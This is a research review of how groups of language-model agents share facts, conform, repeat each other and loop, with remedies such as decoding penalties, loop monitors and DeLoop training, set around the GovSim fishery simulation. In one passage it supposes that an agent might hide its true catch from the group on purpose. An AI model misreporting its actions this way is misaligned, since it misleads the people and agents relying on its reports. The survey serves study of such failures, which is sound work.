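Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, to test whether groups share what they know. All members receive some facts that favor a wrong option, and each also receives facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right option only by combining the private facts. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people find this hard because they bring up shared facts more often than private ones and favor facts that support the option they already prefer. *Consilience* (2026) reports that they also repeat the shared facts more.

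Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose North Hill, East Town or West City as a place of safety. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have supplies or shelter. Each agent also knows something the others don't: the river has almost reached the bridge to West City, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out East Town and West City and leave North Hill, which still has a driveway.

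Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The groups failed mostly because agents didn't share the facts they had. When the researchers forced every GPT-4.1 agent to share all its facts in the first round, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%.

People find these tasks difficult too. On three of them, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

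GovSim barely tests this ability, because the mayor's report shows every agent what each of the others caught. The agents may have different plans and reasons, but each knows few facts about the lake that the others don't.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

An agent can also mention a fact early on, only for it to disappear from later messages. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, developed a method called DelibTrace to measure this:

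1. GPT-5 splits the background of an issue into short, separate facts. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue.
2. The program gives each agent some of the facts and a starting position, either yes or no.
3. The agents discuss the issue for three rounds. Depending on the version, messages go to everyone or pass through a tree or a chain of agents.
4. After each round, a language model lists the facts and the position in each agent's message.

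The researchers used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles. The table gives the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when agents discussed the news issues and every agent received all the messages.

| Model playing every agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
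| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

Across all models, topics and layouts, groups lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts by the third round. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the loss, because GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds about the news without seeing one another's messages lost only 19.2%, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion.

Wan and colleagues also report losses of 60.5% to 84.8% for individual agents, but these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Their printed formula takes the number of facts that appear in both an agent's first set and its latest message, and divides it by the number that appear in either. An agent that started with three facts, kept them all and picked up three more from others would score only 50%, although it did what deliberation requires.

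The agents' positions also became more alike. The researchers measured this with entropy, calculated from the shares of agents answering yes and no. With natural logarithms, a group of five split three to two has an entropy of 0.67, a four-to-one split has 0.50, and a unanimous group has 0. With GPT-4.1, entropy fell steadily over the three rounds. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the setup, the final majority matched the answer the model gave without discussion. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so the model's own leaning had a moderate influence.

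When the researchers told agents to be stubborn, more disagreement survived but the number of surviving facts hardly changed, so lasting disagreement isn't proof of deliberation either.

Agents can drop some facts without harm. An agent that ends with "8 tons each" doesn't need to restate the stock, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that any discussion has to leave out some detail. They therefore used GPT-5 to judge whether the remaining facts gave a misleading picture of the issue. By the third round, GPT-5 judged the picture misleading for 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news issues.

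They also ran discussions of dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the groups got 19.2% of them wrong. This test can't measure the overall effect of discussion, because it left out the dilemmas that the single model had misjudged and a group might have corrected.

### Scoring the process separately from the result

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, looked for signs of imitation, domination and early collapse in the debate itself. In their framework, developed at Virginia Tech, each agent states a position from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. A language model rates the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1. The framework then calculates four scores:

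- Engagement is the average distance that agents move between rounds, with each move weighted by the quality of the reasoning.
- Responsiveness measures how often agents move closer to the others' previous average, with the same weighting.
- Influence asymmetry is high if most moves go towards the earlier position of a single agent.
- Balance is low if agreement arrives all at once or if the group swings back and forth.

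In symbols, with $x_a^t$ for the position of agent $a$ in round $t$, $q_a^t$ for the quality of its reasoning, $A$ agents and $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\lvert x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\rvert.$$

Balance uses the standard deviation of the positions as a measure of disagreement. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

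where $C_{\text{total}}$ is the total fall in disagreement, $C_{\max}$ is the largest fall in one round, and $V$ counts reversals between rising and falling disagreement. If disagreement falls from 1.2 to 0 in a single step, balance is 0. If it falls by 0.4 in each of three steps, balance is 0.67.

Pitre and colleagues spoiled debates among GPT-4o agents to check the scores. Telling agents to agree without evidence cut engagement by 64%. Adding a dominant agent cut the score for evenly shared influence by 83%, and forcing early agreement cut balance by 76%.

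The researchers also showed people 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics, and asked which debate in each pair was better deliberation. Whether the agents reached consensus predicted people's choices only 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The average of the four process scores predicted them 70% to 75% of the time. Some of this advantage comes from the instructions, which asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the same qualities the scores measure.

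On test questions with known answers, debates with high process scores recovered from a wrong initial majority 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. This link is also partly a result of how the scores are defined, because a group in which no agent changes its answer can't recover and gets an engagement score of zero.

Copying could still count as deliberation under the framework. An agent that repeats another agent's good argument moves towards the group, and the model that rates reasoning might give the copied argument full credit, so researchers should also check word overlap. Unequal influence isn't always a fault. If only Kate has noticed that the lake holds 80 tons rather than 100, the others should follow her.

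### Would the agents have changed their minds anyway?

An agent may change its answer after a discussion for reasons unrelated to what the others wrote. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes. Five GPT-4o agents first answered multiple-choice questions on their own. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. The five agents and 1,040 questions gave 5,200 cases, each starting from the same first answer in all three conditions.

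| What the agent did | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's answer on receiving only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted another agent's answer only on receiving the reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

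Hao and colleagues call these 960 cases strict conformity. They report its rate as 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer when alone. The 37% rate for reconsidering alone is a share of all 5,200 cases, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

The 37% also applies only to this model and these questions. On the same test, the rate was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Some strict conformity may be due to chance, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it if the researchers had asked again in the same words.

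Conformity corrected slightly more errors than it introduced. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The 487 changes that required reasoning look most like deliberation, but they introduced more errors (166) than they corrected (146). A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had exchanged reasoning or reconsidered alone.

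An agent can learn the right answer from the others only if at least one of them has it. In about half the cases where an agent kept a wrong answer when alone, none of the others had the right one. When at least one did, agents with wrong answers adopted the right one more often than agents with right answers adopted a wrong one, by about 9 percentage points after adjusting for how many others supported the original answer.

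Another of their experiments tested whether agents examine the reasons they receive. One other agent presented a wrong answer in different ways, in cases the researchers chose because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it came without reasons, 78.2% when it came with general text that didn't solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with specific but faulty reasoning. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. GPT-4o apparently responded to anything that resembled an argument, though the length of the messages may also have had an effect. Only the faulty reasoning made DeepSeek more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

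### Agreement on labels

Groups can also converge when a task has no correct answer. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models labelled online comments by theme. Each model proposed a short label for a comment, then revised it over one to five rounds while receiving summaries of the discussion.

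The labels generally became more alike in wording. With one of the prompts, the average ROUGE-L overlap in groups of five was 0.62 after one round and 0.71 after five. For pairs of models with the same prompt, however, overlap was lower after five rounds (0.69) than after one (0.77).

In groups of three and five, the range of meanings covered by the labels also narrowed, most sharply after the first exchange. This resembles the semantic collapse in open-ended talk, but in labeling it may be a sign of success, because people who label texts in teams also try to agree.

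The models also sounded more certain over time, using more words like "clearly" relative to words like "might". They had received no new information about the comments, only one another's views. The study had no correct labels and no record of why each model changed its mind, so it can't show whether the models found better labels or just copied one another.

### Is discussion better than picking the best answer?

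Even genuine deliberation may not be worth using if a simpler method works as well. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. The simple method, in which GPT-4o picked the best draft, won 82.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best of three "deliberation" methods.

This result is weak evidence about deliberation because the test has serious problems. GPT-4o chose the winning draft for the simple method and also judged the comparison, so it may have favored its own earlier choice. The researchers describe separate comparisons between each method and the simple one, yet the four published win rates add up to about 100%, as if each question had a single winner. Two of the three methods involve no discussion, because one model just ranks or scores the drafts. In the third, agents debate, but each must defend the draft it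 was given. None of the methods lets agents change their positions in response to good reasons.

### When discussion corrects errors

Agents that exchange good arguments will often agree too, and discussion sometimes improves their decisions. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of information from the effect of discussion. In one task, a leader and two workers had to assign jobs within limited resources, but each knew only part of what was available. The paper compares this group with a single fully informed agent and with a fully informed group that still held a discussion. The table gives the average reward as a percentage of the best possible.

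| Model | Group with divided information | Single agent with all information | Group with all information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

With all the information available, every model did better in a group than alone. GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini even did slightly better in a group with divided information. Wang and colleagues read some of these cases and found that discussion had given agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes. But the single agent had only one round to decide, while the groups had up to six. A single agent with several rounds to reconsider might have caught the same mistakes, as GPT-4o did on some of the multiple-choice questions.

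Other studies find gains and losses in the same experiment. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debates among small models from 2023 and 2024. Debate raised one mixed group's accuracy on school mathematics from 88.4% to 92.8%, but lowered another's on general knowledge from 40% to 28%. Overall, more agents switched from right to wrong answers than from wrong to right, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4o's strict conformity.

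The mix of models may partly explain such differences. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of language models judge debates about science and technology. When the panel members were all alike, correct minorities gave way to wrong majorities more often than wrong minorities gave way to correct ones. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Standard GovSim, where one model plays all five fishermen, is closer to the panels whose members were alike.

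### How to tell deliberation from copying

Agreement is good evidence of deliberation if the agents reach a conclusion that none of them could have reached alone, and if that conclusion changes when the facts or reasons behind it change. Checking this requires the agents' first positions and a comparison group that gets the same number of attempts but exchanges no messages.

A small change to GovSim would make such a test possible. The mayor would stop announcing the catches and the remaining stock, so each agent would know only its own catch. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and Kate, Emma and John catch 10 tons each, Jack catches 15 and Luke catches 20. If all five report their catches, they can work out that 35 tons remain, that the stock will double to 70, and that the sustainable limit is 7 tons each. If the others copy Kate's "I caught 10 tons", they will conclude that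 50 tons remain and settle on 10 tons each.

Both groups would agree unanimously, but only the first would have the right limit. Luke might also hide his 20-ton catch on purpose, so the researcher would have to compare each reported catch with the real one and read any private reasoning. To check that the agents used the figures and didn't guess, the researcher could change Luke's catch from 20 tons to 10 and rerun the discussion. A group that pools its facts should raise its limit from 7 tons to 9.

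## Which remedies work, and what do they do to the experiment?

Researchers can try to prevent these failures at any stage, from the prompt to the choice of models. Many remedies make repeated text less likely. That helps when an agent is stuck in a loop, but it can distort an experiment in which agents sometimes have good reason to repeat each other.

### Changes to the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask the agents to avoid repetition, which GovSim's prompt already does. The simulated housemates in Curvo and colleagues' experiment presumably had the same instruction and copied one another anyway. There seems to be no published comparison of GovSim discussions with and without the instruction, so it may still help a little. It may also lead agents to reword messages they would otherwise have copied, which would lower the overlap scores without adding any ideas.

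A prompt should also identify who is speaking and which speaker the model is playing. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) varied this information in group chats where seven different models discussed projects such as a food delivery app. Two language models labeled each message for behaviors such as leading, agreeing and giving technical detail. El Kandoussi then used cosine similarity to compare the agents' profiles, meaning the mix of behaviors in each agent's messages.

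When the prompt gave the agents neutral names such as Agent-A, their average similarity was 0.56. It rose to 0.77 when the prompt used the models' real names, as all the agents became more technical, and to 0.89 when the prompt was empty. Leaving out only the agent's own name raised it to 0.68, though that difference may be due to chance. Clear, neutral names seem to help agents behave differently from one another, but these scores don't measure how often agents copy text.

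The orchestrator can also put an agent's own messages in the assistant block and everyone else's in the user block. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating conversations between characters, stores the history by speaker and builds a separate version for each agent. Jack's version attributes Kate's proposal to a partner and his reply to himself, and Kate's version reverses this. In a group, each partner also needs a name, or Jack can't tell Kate's proposal from Luke's. Putting the others in the user block may encourage agents to treat one another as clients, as some of the negotiating agents seemed to do, and this could be mistaken for cooperation.

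In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested a more drastic change. They left the model's own earlier replies out of its prompt in conversations between people and a single model. In the fishery, the same change could stop Luke from continuing his own slogan, but his prompt would also no longer include his promise to take only 10 tons.

Removing part of an agent's history can even cause repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) deleted the record of the latest call from the histories of some agents that use software tools. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated that call 48.8% of the time without the record and 3.3% of the time with it.

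### Changes to how the program picks tokens

Raising the temperature makes loops less likely. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that open reasoning models generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid them. But the outputs then vary from run to run, so a researcher needs more runs to measure the same difference.

Stop sequences can cut off extra turns, and constrained output can prevent format errors by blocking every token that would break the required format. After "Next speaker:", for example, the program could allow only the names of the five fishermen. Every nomination would then be valid, even if the model had given most of its probability to something else. Because the program would enforce the format, an error rate of zero would be little evidence that the model can follow the format without help. A leaked label could still appear inside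 the message.

A required format can reduce echoing as well as help the parser, as the role-stating form did in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations. But an experiment that uses such a form tests whether agents can keep a role when the program makes them restate it every turn. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that most research on groups of agents relies on shared formats such as JSON. The paper instead tests agents in unrestricted language, because agents that meet outside a laboratory may have no agreed format.

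#### Penalties on repeated text

Penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A standard repetition penalty lowers them by a fixed amount, however often the token has occurred. A frequency penalty grows with each use:

$$z_i' = z_i - f\,c_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $c_i$ is the number of times it has appeared and $f$ is the strength of the penalty.

Both penalties also lower the scores of tokens that every text needs. Ginart and colleagues explain that a strong repetition penalty can stop a model from using spaces and periods. With a frequency penalty, a model may repeat one token until that token's score falls too far, then start repeating another.

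Their own method, the LZ penalty, targets repeated passages instead. It borrows from Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind gZip. A token that continues a repeated passage takes up almost no extra space in the compressed text, so the program gives it the lowest adjustment. The new score of token $a$ is $z_a' = z_a + \alpha\Delta_a$, with

$$\Delta_a = \begin{cases} \log_2 V & \text{if } a \text{ does not appear in the recent text,} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if } a \text{ appears } \delta \text{ tokens back but does not continue a match,} \\ \log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if } a \text{ continues a match of } l \text{ tokens at distance } d. \end{cases}$$

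Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and $\alpha$ is the strength. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the adjustment ranges from about -1 to 17. Ginart and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.15, so a completely new token can gain up to 2.7 points over one that continues a repeated passage. At temperature 1, that maximum gain multiplies the new token's probability relative to the repeated token's by about 15.

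The researchers compared the LZ penalty with the repetition and frequency penalties on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using difficult science questions and competition mathematics. They checked for degenerate repetition by using GPT-4o as a judge and by searching for any string that occurred at least 20 times. At low temperatures, the best repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of answers, and the frequency penalty did much worse. The LZ penalty reduced the rate to almost zero, even with greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. It slowed text generation by at most 0.55%.

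This is good evidence for long answers from a single model, but Ginart and colleagues didn't test group discussions. They expect the penalty to cause trouble when a task calls for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times. They also say that recent leading chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, so a GovSim run with one of those models might gain little from it.

### Repairs after the model has replied

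A program can delete leaked labels before a message enters the transcript. If Emma writes "Eight works for me. Next speaker: Luke", the other agents receive only the first sentence, so the label can't spread. This is probably the least harmful remedy if the researcher keeps the original output. But a program that deletes everything from the label onwards would also delete any objection Emma added after it.

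Stray technical text can also influence what agents discuss. El Kandoussi deliberately included an eighth agent whose model the provider had retired, so every call to it returned an error notice to the whole group. In 6 of the 21 standard runs, other agents commented on the missing agent, took over its work or gave that work to another agent. Filtering out the notices would have removed what these agents were responding to.

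Another repair is to reject a copied message and call the model again. With greedy decoding, the second output will usually be the same as the first, so the program also has to change the prompt or raise the temperature. The agent then writes its replacement message under different conditions from the rest of the discussion.

Blocking repetition doesn't necessarily change the model's tendency to repeat. Chen and colleagues tested a program that refused repeated tool calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program. Likewise, a discussion may contain no copied turns only because the orchestrator rejected them and retried until the model wrote something else.

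#### A monitor outside the discussion

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) tested a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning after every second step. If the monitor finds a loop, it adds advice to the agent's prompt. One version uses the language model to do the checking, and the other uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and adds no measurable computing time.

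On the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), the language-model version reduced the word overlap between consecutive steps by 52% to 62% in two sessions. The benefit largely disappeared in a broader test with six tasks and three runs per task, where the average effect was a negligible increase in repetition of 0.014 standard deviations.

Khan and Khan conclude that monitors help most with tasks that are prone to loops. In their summary, the language-model version raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations on those tasks, but its results for the two tasks in that group were +0.71 and -0.82, which average to about zero. The classifier reduced repetition more, by 0.65 standard deviations across the six tasks, but with wide variation. Its training tasks also overlapped with the test tasks, and its training data in that experiment included only three examples of faulty reasoning. Khan and Khan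 call the work a feasibility study, and it doesn't establish that either monitor would help a group.

In GovSim, the monitor's advice could affect how much the agents fish as well as how they talk. "You are repeating yourselves, so consider how many fish are left" might break a loop, but it could also lower Luke's catch by reminding him of the stock. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the same advice at random times to groups that aren't in a loop.

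### Training on an agent's own loops

DeLoop, a method from Chen and colleagues, changes the model itself. They define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. In one example, an agent has to visit every server on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same one each time because it hasn't yet marked that server as visited. Later in the run, it marks the server and moves on.

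The training program pairs the repeated search with the later escape, and trains the model to prefer the escape in the situation where it had repeated itself. If $x$ is the history, $y^+$ the escape and $y^-$ the repeated call, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

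where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model, $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls as the escape becomes more likely relative to the repeated call. No person or other model has to label the data.

On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. Its task success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Training on random pairs of actions from the same runs didn't help, so the improvement depended on identifying the loops.

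The training also discouraged some reasonable repetition. Chen and colleagues found that when a call was worth trying again because it had already produced a different result once, the original model repeated it 51.7% of the time and the trained model 36.1%.

This drawback could be greater in a discussion. If a repeated tool call returns an identical result, the repeat added nothing, but a message returns no result to check. If Jack repeats Kate's "8 tons each", he may be copying her or making a commitment, and a training program that treated every repeat as a loop would discourage both. Training would also change the model, so its survival time in GovSim wouldn't be a score for the original.

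### Mixing different models

A group of different models should produce fewer identical messages, because its members have different habits. El Kandoussi's study is the largest test of this idea among those covered here, with 208 runs and 13,786 messages across all its conditions. The average similarity between agents' behavior profiles was 0.56 in mixed groups (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65) and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B (0.80 to 0.89).

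The difference is clear, but it concerns kinds of behavior, such as leading or making small talk. Seven agents could differ in how often they do these things and still all copy Kate's proposal. The same-model groups all used one model, and another might have given a different result. El Kandoussi didn't measure whether mixed groups produced better plans.

He also ran the agents alone, and only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the behaviors, compared with 64.3% in groups. He concludes that the differences between agents emerge from interaction. But an agent on its own has nobody to agree with or lead, so some of these behaviors would disappear even if each model had fixed habits.

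Mixing models also changes the cooperation score, as it did when GPT-4o-mini joined Curvo and colleagues' GPT-4-turbo agents. A researcher who mixed models only to reduce copying might conclude that more varied discussions harm cooperation, when in fact the added model had taken too many fish before the first discussion. Testing each model in a group of its own would help reveal this.

### Four agents confirm one figure

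The harm from suppressing repetition is easiest to see when agents have already agreed. Suppose the lake holds 80 tons and Kate has proposed a limit of 8 tons each. Jack, Emma, Luke and John reply in that order, each with a 90% chance of confirming 8 and a 10% chance of naming 9 instead. With no remedy, all four confirm the limit 66% of the time, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

Now add a frequency penalty of 0.3. If every message so far contains "8" twice and none contains "9", the chance that each agent confirms the limit falls as the discussion goes on:

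| Agent | Earlier uses of "8" | Chance of confirming 8 tons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jack | 2 | 83% |
| Emma | 4 | 73% |
| Luke | 6 | 60% |
| John | 8 | 45% |

The chance that all four confirm falls to 16%. With greedy decoding, the first three would confirm 8, and John would name 9 only because the others had already used 8 so often. He would appear to be bargaining for more fish.

The LZ penalty could have the same effect on Jack's first reply. If "8" continued a three-token match 20 tokens back and "9" were absent from the recent text, his chance of confirming would fall from 90% to 39%. An agent could instead write "eight" or "that limit", so the real effect of either penalty would probably be smaller.

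These calculations assume that the penalty covers the transcript as well as the new message, but some software applies it only to the new message. In that case, Jack can freely confirm Kate's figure, but he can also copy her whole proposal, because the penalty prevents loops only within a message.

Regenerating copied messages removes agreement in another way. Suppose 80% of the confirmations resemble an earlier message and none of the replies naming 9 do. For every 100 outputs, the program rejects 72 confirmations and keeps 18, along with all 10 replies naming 9. An agent's chance of confirming falls from 90% to 64% (18 out of 28), and all four agents confirm only 17% of the time. The group seems more divided even though the model's first replies haven't changed.

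A researcher could avoid this by adding an "Accepted limit:" field, so that agents can confirm the figure without repeating it in their messages. But if the program copies that field into the agents' notes, every agent starts the next harvest with an explicit number. Silverio et al. found that explicit numbers in the prompt improve GovSim scores, so a rise in survival might come from the added field. For agreed figures, it is usually safer to leave the repetition and count it.

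### Principles for valid simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six conditions for using groups of agents to study social behavior. It audited 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91.1% failed to meet at least one condition. The table shows the results for the 28 studies of public goods and shared resources. Each percentage excludes studies that gave too little information.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
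|---|---|---:|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or traits | 80.0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to invented totals | 96.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 95.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 57.9% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is testing | 10.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 29.6% |

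The principle of minimal control matters most when researchers choose a remedy. The audit separates instructions that a simulation needs in order to run, such as an output format, from instructions about behavior. An instruction breaks the principle if the simulation could run without it but the reported behavior would probably disappear. By that test, "Next speaker:" is acceptable, and "Avoid repetition" is acceptable in a study of catches but not in one that presents varied conversation as spontaneous.

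One of the paper's five reproductions shows how much such an instruction can matter. In an earlier simulation of fake news, the prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits one's existing beliefs. When the researchers removed it, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The 57.9% in the table is uncertain, however, because six language models made those judgments and agreed only moderately with people (average kappa 0.49).

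The Profile principle is also directly relevant to copying, since identical agents tend to write identical messages. But a study passes the audit if its agents have any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a personality or a role, so five copies of one model with different jobs would pass. Memory helps agents keep their agreements, but it also lets a slogan or leaked label carry over from one month to the next. Realism would give researchers a human baseline for repetition, though the principles aren't meant for studies that make claims only about AI groups.

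The unawareness principle matters for the cooperation score, because a model that recognizes a textbook problem about overfishing may limit its catch for that reason, but it has little to do with copied turns or leaked labels. The interaction principle is too weak to rule out these failures, because agents that copy each other's messages still count as interacting. A simulation could therefore meet all six principles even if most of its turns were copied.

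### What researchers should report

Since every remedy can alter the result, a study of cooperation through discussion should publish enough for others to check its effect:

1. Raw transcripts, with every model output before and after repair. El Kandoussi published the transcripts of all 208 runs.
2. The parser and the failure rule, including what happens when a label is missing, what counts as a copied turn, and how many times the program tries again.
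3. Failure rates for each model, both per message and per run, counted before any repair.
4. Rules for excluding runs, written before the experiment. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, the researchers registered their audit plan in advance and later published five changes to it, with a reason for each.
5. Cooperation scores with and without the affected runs.
6. Results from the same simulation with no discussion and with a shuffled discussion.

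The two sets of scores can differ a lot. Suppose five runs last 12, 12, 12, 2 and 2 months, and both short runs contain degenerate repetition. Average survival is 8 months with all the runs and 12 without the affected ones. If repetition caused the collapses, the higher figure shows what a working discussion could achieve. If the model's poor reasoning caused both the repetition and the collapses, excluding those runs hides its worst results.

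Shuffling the discussion helps show whether its content matters. Agents with 80 tons in their lake could receive a discussion from another run, where the lake held 60 tons and the group agreed on 6 tons each. The mayor's report would still give the correct stock. If the agents take 6 tons each, they are following the number in the transcript. If they take 8, they have probably worked out the limit for themselves. The researcher could also put a group's own messages in random order. If the catches stay the same, the agents may have used the numbers in the messages, but they didn't need the exchange of replies.
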